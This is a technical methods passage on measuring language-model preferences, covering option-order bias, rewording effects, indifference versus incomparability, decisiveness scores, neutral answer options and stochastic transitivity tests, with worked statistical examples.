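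Buchanan and Foster's data indicate how large the bias is, at least in small and medium-sized open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the bias averaged 0.56 and varied by only about 0.07 between easier and harder menus, which is consistent with a constant bias. For Gemma 2, it averaged 0.79 and varied by 0.90, so a constant bias describes the data poorly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, with each pair compared in both directions. When the response scale included a neutral "No preference" midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. Without the midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of the countries.

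That ranking counts against the idea that GPT-4o expresses indifference just by sticking to one side, because the effect of such a habit would have canceled out across the two directions. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers largely result from the question format. GPT-4o could also have a weak preference that it doesn't express when a neutral reply is available.

Option order probably breaks ties in some pairs and overrides weak preferences in others. If a model's choice between two options depends on their order, it is safer to record the pair as undetermined and to report indifference only after a closer test.

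### Estimating one bias across many pairs

Instead of correcting each pair separately, a researcher can estimate the bias from all the answers at once. The version of Bradley–Terry in *DIAL* adds one order term for each model:

log-odds of choosing i over j = s(i) − s(j) + a × b,

where s is an option's score, and a is 1 if option i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The researcher fits the scores and b together. Ten answers out of ten for one pair no longer force an infinite estimate, because the same options appear in other pairs. The fit can still fail if, for example, one option wins every comparison.

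*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that position bias is easier to correct than many other biases because researchers can change the order of the options without changing the options themselves. A bias toward longer descriptions favors the same option in both orders, so researchers can't distinguish it from a preference for that option by looking at the choices alone.

Estimating the order term b does not strictly require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose the horse is listed before the kayak, the kayak before the $10, and the $10 before the horse. Adding the three log-odds cancels the options' scores and leaves 3b. This shortcut is fine for ranking responses but can mislead a study of coherence. If the model picks the first option each time, the answers could come from position bias or from a preference cycle, and the formula counts the whole effect as bias. Showing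 each pair in both orders separates the two explanations.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models and checked the fitted rankings against human judgments. When they swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons, a pooled fit that ignored order became much worse. The fits with an order term stayed stable, both in this test and after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

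The weak point for preference research is the assumption that each model has a single b. Buchanan and Foster estimated a bias of +0.30 for Qwen 3 8B on one set of investment pairs and −0.97 on a random set. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. In a pool that mixes good and poor options, these opposite biases could average to nearly zero, and a single b would then leave close choices uncorrected. Researchers would do better to fit separate order terms for different kinds of pairs, or at least to check whether b changes between them.

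### Rewording the question

Swapping the options leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so it cannot remove an effect of wording. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such effects by fitting utilities again for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under five kinds of change:

- translation into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
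- rephrased questions, such as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- other labels, including Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta, 1/2 and X/Y
- long software-engineering logs placed before the question

The reported correlations between the fitted utilities are high in every case. The baseline is a set of randomly generated utilities, which are unrelated to the fitted ones by construction.

High correlations show that the broad ranking is preserved, but they are weak evidence about close choices. If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs they rank in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. At r = 0.99, that is 4.5%, or about 5,600 pairs in a pool of 500 outcomes. These reversals are concentrated among outcomes with similar utilities. If two outcomes are a tenth of a standard deviation apart in one set, there is about a 31% chance that their order is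 reversed in the other.

A high correlation between wordings can hide far more disagreement when the options fall into clusters. The chooser from the previous section only distinguishes gifts from disasters. Suppose its fitted utilities vary randomly around 1 for gifts and −1 for disasters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that this variation is independent for each wording. The utilities from two wordings would then correlate at 0.99, but the wordings would disagree about a quarter of all pairs, because half of the pairs lie within a cluster and half of those would change order.

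Rewording can also change a coherence score directly. Buchanan and Foster asked about the same investments using their standard prompt, a compact table, and a sentence with neutral synonyms. With the neutral sentence, the share of testable triplets on which Gemma 2's choices were transitive fell from 98.6% to 89.0%.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite problem, in that its choices were coherent under each wording but reflected different preferences from one wording to another. They were transitive in at least 97.9% of testable triplets under all three wordings, but the model's estimated risk aversion was 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with the neutral sentence, and 0.0002 with the table, a value at which risk hardly affected its choices.

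Khan and colleagues found that format also had large effects on survey answers. They gave five models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the answer scale, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a separate task, models compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

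These findings are compatible with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering*. Khan and colleagues measured shifts in answers at temperature 0, where a tiny change in the log-odds can flip a reply, so their method is sensitive to changes when two options are nearly tied. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers over both orders, and their outcomes ranged from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, so their method mostly detects large differences.

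A more useful check is to count the pairs that reverse between two wordings, grouped by how close the options are, and compare that with the number that reverse between two runs of the same wording. If 6% of close pairs reverse when the wording is repeated and 15% reverse when it changes, sampling noise could account for only six of the 15 percentage points.

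## Indifference, incomparability and refusal

Some pairs still come out near even after a correction for option order. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak in 10 of 20 answers and shows no lean toward either letter. At least five different causes could produce this count:

- The model is indifferent and ranks the horse and the kayak equally.
- The two are incomparable for the model. It prefers neither, and a small improvement to one of them would not settle the choice.
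- The model lacks information. It might prefer the horse for someone with a stable, and the prompt doesn't mention one.
- The model would refuse to compare them if it could, and it picks a letter arbitrarily because the prompt demands one.
- The model has opposed tendencies. It firmly favors the horse in half of its replies and the kayak in the other half.

A forced choice records a probability of 0.5 whether the model is indifferent between two outcomes, cannot compare them, or refuses to choose. A fitted utility scale then gives the two outcomes the same utility, which is correct only if the model is indifferent.

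Measures of randomness also do not distinguish between equal options, incomparable options and uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers entropy, which is highest when every option has the same probability. Any of these three causes can raise it.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by improving one option slightly and comparing again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the careers are not equally good.

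Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses this reasoning under the name "Small-Improvement Argument". A version about preferences is older. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. It works as follows, with x+ as a slightly better version of x:

1. The chooser prefers x+ to x, and prefers neither x nor y to the other.
2. Suppose the chooser is indifferent between x and y.
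3. By transitivity, the chooser must then prefer x+ to y.
4. If the chooser does not prefer x+ to y, the supposition in step 2 is false, and x and y are incomparable.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a chooser who has no preference between A and B, and still has none when either option is slightly improved (A+ against B, or A against B+). Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". It is useful to test both improvements because the chooser might have a slight preference for B to begin with. Improving A might then only make the two options equally preferred, but improving B would produce a clear preference for B+.

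The test is usually read as showing incomparability if x+ fails to beat y and indifference if x+ wins. The inference to indifference is weaker, because a legal career with ten times the salary might beat the musical career even if the original two were incomparable. The improvement therefore has to be small, and even then a win for x+ shows only that any range of incomparability is narrower than the improvement. The improvement also has to be noticeable, because the argument needs a chooser who prefers x+ to x.

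Philosophers disagree about what it shows when a small improvement to one option doesn't make the chooser prefer it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than", and Gustafsson (2013) also objects that some of the comparisons may be indeterminate. Others hold that one option is better but the chooser doesn't know which. Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", which holds between options that are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. A researcher can record that an improvement made no difference without settling this dispute. But the argument assumes transitivity, so if a model's choices often cycle, the same pattern could be another inconsistency.

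### Running the test on a language model

With a language model, the test becomes a comparison of choice probabilities:

1. Find a pair with a choice probability near 0.5 in the combined answers from both orders. Confirm it with new answers, because some pairs will look even by chance.
2. Add something small and clearly good to one option, such as $50 to the kayak. Check that the model prefers the kayak with $50 to the kayak alone.
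3. Compare the kayak and $50 with the horse.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the $50 added to the horse.

A Bradley–Terry model predicts the result of step 3. If the horse and the kayak have equal scores, the kayak with $50 should beat the horse as often as it beats the kayak without the money. If it beats the kayak without the money 95% of the time, a rate near 95% against the horse would support indifference. A rate of 52% would mean that the $50 hardly affects the choice between the kayak and the horse, even though it usually decides the choice between two kayaks.

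The 52% result still doesn't prove incomparability. Imagine a chooser that has a complete ranking each time it answers, but whose valuation of kayaks varies by hundreds of dollars from one answer to the next. Within any one question, both kayaks get the same valuation, so the extra $50 always wins. Against the horse, the variation swamps it. Opposed tendencies produce the same result, and so can missing information. The test can therefore count against indifference, but other checks have to separate the remaining causes:

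| Cause of the even split | Effect of a small improvement | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The improved option wins | Smaller improvements also win |
| Incomparability | Little or none | The split remains when the prompt adds relevant details |
| Missing information | Often little | Adding the missing details settles the choice |
| Refusal | Little or none | The model declines when it can reply freely |
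| Opposed tendencies | Little or none | Each line of reasoning leads firmly to one option |

Wang is more pessimistic, arguing that choice behavior alone cannot clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. According to Wang, no study had shown language models identifying options as incomparable. Wang's pessimism seems justified for uncertainty, but it goes too far for equality, because an exactly indifferent chooser should prefer whichever option has the $50 added.

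The test needs fewer answers when the improvement has a larger effect on the choice probability. If the improved kayak beats the plain one only 60% of the time, it takes about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of telling whether it beats the horse 60% of the time rather than 50%. If it beats the plain one 88% of the time, about a dozen answers are enough. Using money as the improvement helps because the two kayaks then differ in nothing else, so even a modest sum can produce a decisive preference.

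In the car example from *Utility Engineering*, the steps between cash offers are too large to distinguish indifference from incomparability. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, and its choice at $3,000 depended on the order of the options. These answers fit a chooser who values the car at exactly $3,000, but also one who has two conflicting valuations, $2,000 and $8,000, and no settled preference for offers in between. An offer of $3,100 would distinguish them, because the first chooser would take the money and the second would remain undecided. With GPT-4o, the researcher would first have to correct the answers for option order.

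Wang proposes an AI agent that works much like the second chooser. It would contain several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and it would treat a choice as hard whenever they disagree. Wang has not tested the idea. Researchers could still use a simulated agent of this kind to check whether their test detects incomparable options, because they would know in advance which of the agent's options are incomparable.

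### Decisiveness as a proxy for completeness

Few studies run small-improvement tests. More studies measure how far choice probabilities are from one half, which Mazeika and colleagues use as a proxy for completeness. They acknowledge that an agent may have "preferential gaps", pairs of options it doesn't decide between, but a forced choice produces an answer even for those pairs. They also caution that decisive preferences could still be randomly arranged.

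Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use an explicit formula. They study "grafting", a way of giving a model new beliefs. They train an early version of the model on invented documents, then add the resulting weight changes to the finished model. To check for damage to its preferences, they collect 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, fit a Thurstonian model with the same variance for every item, and calculate

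decisiveness = average of |2P(x chosen over y) − 1|

over all 124,750 pairs, where P is the fitted probability. A fully ambivalent model scores 0, and a model that always follows a firm ranking scores 1.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.8 out of 100 before any training on the documents. Training the finished model directly on them lowered the score to 41.6 on average, while grafting lowered it to 73.3. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the corresponding scores were 65.3, 33.4 and 44.5. Nutter and colleagues interpret the declines as a loss of preference coherence.

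A chooser can be perfectly coherent and still score close to 0 on decisiveness. Suppose it cares only about whether an outcome involves a death, and 25 of the 500 outcomes do. It always picks an outcome without a death over one with a death, and picks at random when both or neither involve one. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and a utility function with two values represents them exactly. But only 11,875 of the 124,750 pairs combine an outcome with a death and one without, so its decisiveness is 0.095, or 9.5 on the 100-point scale. Nutter and colleagues write that a valid utility function requires the model to prefer one item over another consistently, which leaves out ties.

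By contrast, the alphabetical program from the first section scores 1, although its choices depend only on spelling. A table that assigns each pair a random winner and never changes its answer also scores 1 if the researcher averages the raw choice probabilities, even though about a quarter of its triplets form cycles. The fitted version used by Nutter and colleagues handles this case much better because no utility scale fits random winners well, so the fitted probabilities stay near one half. With 50 comparisons per item, as in their design, and randomly chosen pairs, the table would score only about 0.16.

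Neither version distinguishes a weaker preference from a flatter answer distribution. In the earlier temperature example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers decisiveness from 0.88 to 0.33 without changing which option the model favors. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. If the fitted means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and each item's variance is 1, then

decisiveness = (2/π) × arctan(s).

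Under this assumption, shrinking all of Llama's utilities by a factor of about five would account for the fall from 84.8 to 41.6 without changing any item's rank. Correlating the utilities from before and after training would help show whether the ranking changed.

Refusals could also affect the score, because Nutter and colleagues divide each answer's token probability by the total for the two answers. They checked this total for their separate questions about whether entities are real. For Qwen3-14B, the median total was below 0.05 in four of the seven question formats.

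Decisiveness is most useful for comparing versions of the same model on the same items and prompts. Training on documents about animal welfare or coding tests is unlikely to make a model indifferent across 500 unrelated items, so a drop by half in decisiveness is a reasonable warning sign of damage. Decisiveness is less useful as a measure of completeness, because it cannot detect a gap in the model's preferences when the model fills it with a firm but arbitrary answer.

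### Adding "Equal Preference" and "Depends"

Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models with and without the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends", to see how these answers affect the match between the values a model endorses in the abstract and those its choices favor in concrete situations.

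Their materials come from earlier work by Chiu and colleagues and cover 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity. For stated preferences, each model compares pairs of values under five wordings, such as "Suppose Privacy and Creativity conflict". For revealed preferences, the model chooses between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, for example as an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other action. These results give each value an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

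All answers are generated at or near temperature 0, and GPT-4o-mini sorts them into the four categories. Mahajan and colleagues then drop the neutral answers, rank the values from 1 to 16 in each setting, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

When neutral answers were available, the models used them for 48.2% to 100% of the stated comparisons. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while variants of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers almost every time. Google's Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. The correlations changed with the format:

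| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Stated preferences only | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Stated and revealed preferences | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to filtering, because a model can now set aside its weak comparisons, which leaves a ranking based on strong ones. They attribute the collapse to a lack of data. Comparing 16 values in both orders under five wordings takes 1,200 questions. If 95% of the answers are neutral, 60 decisive ones remain, or seven to eight per value. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that a model's choices contradict its stated values.

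### Missing preferences and trained hedging

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference, but their "Depends" answer is hard to interpret because the prompts combine it with "cannot decide". It could express incomparability, missing information or a polite refusal. A model with complete preferences could also answer "Depends" correctly, because whether privacy should take priority over creativity depends on the situation, even if the model has a firm preference in every fully described case. The dilemmas do supply a situation, so this explanation is weaker for them, and near-total neutrality there looks more like a habit.

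Training can create a habit of neutrality. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to take no stance. Some of the training responses came from the same model with an added instruction not to endorse or criticize anything. After training, a language model judge classified 45% of its responses as neutral on one data set and 96% on another. Commercial developers may not train for neutrality so directly, but the experiment shows that a high neutral rate need not reflect how close the options are.

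Hedging can also depend on which group a question is about. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) examined answers to questions about human rights, where the expected answer was full endorsement. In four of seven models, the rate of hedging depended significantly on the identity group named in the question. A model that had only learned to be cautious about certain groups would produce this result even if their rights were no harder for it to weigh.

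The reply format can also affect whether a model takes a side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt did not mention neutrality, and initial tests suggested that an explicit neutral option made it more likely to stay neutral. *Think Again!* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models refused subjective questions much less often when they reasoned before answering. It also found that models described their own views as more neutral than their answers to individual questions implied. A neutral answer therefore may not mean that the model lacks a preference.

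Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often a model opts out unnecessarily. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models information about someone else's preferences and asked what followed from it. Only some of the questions had a definite answer. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize the unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the information settled the answer.

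In the same study, when the information did not determine which of two bundles the person preferred, all four models almost always favored the bundle with the better top item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. They rarely said they were assuming this. A model could fill gaps in its own preferences with a similar rule, in which case its forced choices would make those preferences look complete.

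A study that offers "Depends" could add several checks:

- Include pairs with an obvious answer, such as a kayak against the same kayak with $50. The rate of "Depends" on these pairs estimates the habit.
- Ask what the answer depends on, add those details to the prompt and ask again. A conditional preference should become decisive, while a habit of hedging should persist.
- Compare the neutral answers with forced choices on the same pairs. If the model picks one option 95% of the time when it has to choose, "Depends" did not mean that it had no tendency either way.
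- Offer separate answers for equality, missing details and refusal. An answer for incomparability would be harder to interpret, since Wang doubts that even most people could distinguish it reliably from indifference or uncertainty.

### The effect of dropping neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues drop neutral answers because keeping them would create many ties in the rankings. This leaves a non-random sample, containing only comparisons in which the model chose one value over the other, and each value may be compared with a different set of others.

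Suppose a model prefers truthfulness to privacy and creativity but gives a neutral answer when comparing truthfulness with each of the other 13 values. Counting only decisive comparisons, truthfulness has a win rate of 100%. Privacy wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and loses three, for a win rate of 80%. Truthfulness therefore ranks higher even though it beat only two values. If each neutral answer counted as half a win, truthfulness would fall to 57% and privacy would stay at 80%.

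The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 may therefore have more than one cause. Dropping weak comparisons could reveal a more stable ranking, as Mahajan and colleagues argue. The additional options could also change how the model answers the comparisons where it still picks a side. A researcher could separate these effects by taking the forced-choice answers and removing only the pairs that received neutral answers when the model had the additional options. If filtering explains the rise, the correlation for the remaining forced-choice answers should also rise to about 0.7.

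Adding a neutral option doesn't always change the results much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to paired questions about social bias. Models used it, but the measured preference between groups rarely moved by more than five percentage points. A model's abstention rate also had little relation to its bias, so a high rate is not evidence that the model's remaining choices are balanced.

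Counting neutral answers as half wins keeps every comparison, but it treats "Depends" as indifference. A safer approach is to calculate the ranking with and without the neutral answers, report the share of neutral answers for each value, and draw conclusions only from the parts of the order that appear in both rankings.

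## Transitivity tests

In the simplest transitivity test, a researcher takes three options, asks about all three pairs and sees whether the answers form a cycle.

Write P(xy) for the probability that the model picks x over y. If the three answers are independent, the probability of a cycle is

P(xy)P(yz)P(zx) + P(yx)P(zy)P(xz),

with one product for each direction in which the cycle can run. For a chooser that flips a fair coin every time, each product is 1/8, so 25% of its triplets form cycles.

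### Cycles from a coherent chooser

A chooser with perfectly consistent scores will still produce some cycles if its answers vary. Every chooser in this table follows a Bradley–Terry model, and the score of y lies halfway between those of x and z:

| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Triplets that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 11% |
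| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2% |

The chooser in the second row has a cycle rate close to that of a random chooser, but its preferences are just as coherent as those of the chooser in the last row. The two rows differ only in how the options are spaced.

The rate also depends on the number of answers per pair. Suppose the researcher asks each question 20 times, counts the majority answer as the choice and breaks ties at random. The rate in the second row then falls from 22% to about 6%, although the chooser hasn't changed. The coin flipper's rate stays at 25% however many answers the researcher collects.

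In a large pool, what matters is how widely the utilities spread compared with the noise in each answer. If the mean utilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each option's utility varies around its mean with variance 1, a Thurstonian chooser's cycle rate for single answers is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(s² / (2s² + 2)).

This gives a cycle rate of 25% when s is 0, 13% when it is 1, 5% when it is 2 and 1% when it is 5. A researcher could therefore lower a model's cycle rate by adding a few hundred disasters and windfalls to a pool of similar options.

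### The rate below 1% in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triplets from their 500 outcomes and reported cycle rates below 1% for the largest models. Random choice would produce cycles in 25% of triplets, so these models were not choosing at random. But the outcomes are so varied that most random triplets contain at least one easy comparison.

A chooser slightly finer than the earlier one, which could only tell gifts from disasters, would achieve the same result. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into six equally large levels, always picks the outcome on the higher level, and flips a coin between outcomes on the same level. A cycle is possible only when all three outcomes in a triplet share a level. About 2.7% of triplets do, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the overall rate is about 0.7%, even though the chooser has no preference among the 83 or so outcomes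 on each level. With only two levels, as in the earlier example, the rate would be 6.2%.

Mazeika and colleagues cite an appendix for the sampling of triplets, but that appendix covers robustness checks and doesn't describe the sampling. Readers therefore can't tell whether a "preference" in a triplet was one answer or the majority of 20, a difference that can change the cycle rate severalfold. The result is good evidence of a coarse order across very different outcomes. To test whether the order extends to options with similar utilities, a researcher could report the cycle rate separately for triplets of such options and compare it with the rate that the fitted scale predicts.

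### Finding a baseline for a cycle rate

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, made a comparison of this kind. They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using a pool of 200 films, a temperature of 0 and a random order for each question. They then simulated two artificial choosers on the same pairs, with the same number of answers per pair:

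| Chooser | Triplets that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25.0% |
| Bradley–Terry model with the fitted scores | 16.1% to 19.9% |
| The eight language models | 3.8% to 12.7% |

Every model produced fewer cycles than a noisy chooser with that model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores would, and Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The 12.7% figure might seem mediocre against the coin-flip baseline alone, but the Bradley–Terry baseline shows that the films often had similar scores.

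The size of that gap depends on the design, however. When a chooser answers every pair in a pool exactly once, the number of cycles follows from the number of wins alone. A triplet without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triplets. For n options, this leaves

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

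An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each option's total wins on average, so if every pair is asked about once, its simulated answers should contain, on average, no more cycles than the real ones. Jee and Shaw may have found more cycles in the simulated answers because they chose pairs adaptively, asking about some repeatedly and others never, or because of details of their fit. The language models may also rank similar films more consistently than the fitted scale predicts.

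In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used the win formula to define a coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. That maximum is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. With five options, at most five of the ten triplets can be cycles. Random choices produce 2.5 cycles on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. With 500 options, at most about a quarter of the triplets can be cycles, and random choices give a coefficient close to 0. The coefficient is useful for complete data, but its values can't be compared between small and large pools.

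The number of cycles also doesn't measure how many choices are out of place. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with options numbered from 0 to 101. A chooser who always prefers the larger number, except for choosing 0 over 2, produces one cycle. If the exception is 0 over 101 instead, there are 100 cycles, because each number from 1 to 100 forms a cycle with 0 and 101.

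Studies may also divide the number of cycles by different totals. Buchanan and Foster score a triplet only if the first two answers form a chain, such as x over y and y over z, and then check whether the third answer agrees. If a model answers at random, the first two answers form a chain half the time, and the third then contradicts it half the time, so the model fails 50% of the scored triplets but produces cycles in only 25% of all triplets. Gemma 2's score of 89.0% under reworded questions would correspond to a cycle rate of about 4% of all triplets, if the researchers had labeled the options in each triplet arbitrarily.

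### Power against random choice

Passing a test is informative only if an incoherent chooser would probably have failed it. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking tests of consumer choice by simulating people who choose at random and counting how many fail. The share that fails is the test's power against random choice.

For a strict test that allows no cycles, the power follows from counting patterns. A pool of n options has 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns of answers, and n! of them match a ranking:

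| Options | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Coin flippers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

A single triplet without a cycle is almost no evidence of coherence, but a set of seven options without a cycle is strong evidence that the choices aren't coin flips. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of incoherence. For example, a chooser that ranks outcomes by seven or more levels, but has no preferences within a level, would pass every time if the seven outcomes all came from different levels.

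The strict test, which allows no cycles, also becomes too harsh as pools grow. In Autenrieth's study of 144 teaching scenarios, only about 0.2% of triplets formed cycles, but that is still roughly 1,000 cycles. Hardly any chooser whose answers vary would pass the test on a pool of that size.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Cycle counts mix two things together: the model's choice probabilities and the luck of the particular answers. Stochastic transitivity concerns only the probabilities. Label the options so that P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least 1/2. The three versions then set different minimums for P(xz):

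| Condition | P(xz) must be at least | Minimum if P(xy) = 0.8 and P(yz) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz) | 0.7 |
| Strong | the larger of P(xy) and P(yz) | 0.8 |

The condition must hold for every such labeling of every triplet. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the model's majority choices to form a ranking, possibly with ties. As Song and colleagues note, it holds exactly when there is a utility function that gives x at least as much utility as y if and only if P(xy) is at least 1/2. It ignores the size of each majority, so choice probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

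The strong version also requires the model to choose x over z at least as reliably as it chooses x over y or y over z. This makes sense if all three options lie on one scale, since x and z are farther apart than either is from y, but it makes less sense when the options differ in kind. The earlier example of the horse and the kayak with an extra $50 can violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the choices are reasonable.

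A fair coin satisfies all three conditions because it picks each option with probability 1/2. The six-level chooser also satisfies them. Both pass because these tests treat random choice between two options as a tie, whereas a cycle count penalizes it.

"MST" is a common abbreviation for moderate stochastic transitivity, but Chawla and colleagues use it for a different measure, based on the difference between the probabilities of the two directions of a cycle. These probabilities are always equal under a Bradley–Terry model, so the measure detects departures from that model in particular.

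### A mixture of transitive orders

Weak stochastic transitivity suits a chooser who has one ranking and sometimes makes a mistake. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that choices may instead vary because the chooser's ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Their mixture model assumes that the chooser draws a complete ranking for each question and follows it without error. P(xy) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y.

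This limits the probabilities that can occur. The chooser places x above y with probability P(xy) and y above z with probability P(yz), so the two must happen together with probability at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1. Whenever they do, transitivity also puts x above z. Therefore P(xz) must be at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, which researchers usually write as the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

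For up to five options, choice probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if every triplet satisfies this inequality under every labeling of its options. With six or more options, they must also satisfy other conditions.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the model with a dissertation advisor who chooses between meeting places. On each of three teaching days, the advisor picks whichever place is closer to that day's classroom. By distance, the rankings are:

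- Monday: alumni center, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni center
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni center, library

If each day is equally likely, the advisor chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the advisor follows a transitive ranking every day. The mixture model still fits, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most the model allows. The same pattern has long been known in voting theory, where three voters with rotated rankings produce a cyclic majority.

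A chooser with P(xy) = 0.9, P(yz) = 0.9 and P(xz) = 0.6 satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because its majority choices follow the ranking x, y, z. But it violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, more than the maximum of 1. Any mixture of rankings with the same P(xy) and P(yz) would have to put x above z at least 80% of the time. A chooser with one ranking could still produce these numbers by applying it less reliably when comparing x with z.

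Here is how these cases and a few others perform on each test:

| P(xy), P(yz), P(xz) | Cycle rate | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 (coin flips) | 25% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.69 (close options) | 22% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 | 15% | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 (the advisor) | 33% | fail | fail | fail | pass |
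| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 33% | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The last two rows have the same cycle rate, which is higher than a coin flipper's, but the weak and mixture tests give conflicting results for both. A cycle rate alone therefore can't distinguish a chooser who switches between rankings from one who applies a single ranking unevenly. The advisor's rate would drop to zero if all three questions came on the same day. Researchers who sample each answer in a separate conversation can't observe this drop, because a language model may switch rankings between prompts.

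For up to five options, moderate stochastic transitivity implies that the mixture model fits. If P(xz) is at least the smaller of P(xy) and P(yz), then P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. Failing the mixture test is therefore more serious than failing strong stochastic transitivity, at least with five or fewer options.

The result of the mixture test can depend on a language model's temperature. If the model answers with a single token and a fixed option order, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, which now satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.55 is 0.95, below the limit of 1. The weak, moderate and strong conditions give the same result at both temperatures because they depend only on the order of the probabilities and on which side of 1/2 they fall.

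### Testing with a limited number of answers

Researchers estimate choice probabilities from sampled answers, so an observed violation may be due to chance. The risk is greatest when the true probabilities are close to even. A model that answers every comparison by coin flip satisfies weak stochastic transitivity exactly, but with five options, its observed majorities will contain at least one cycle about 88% of the time.

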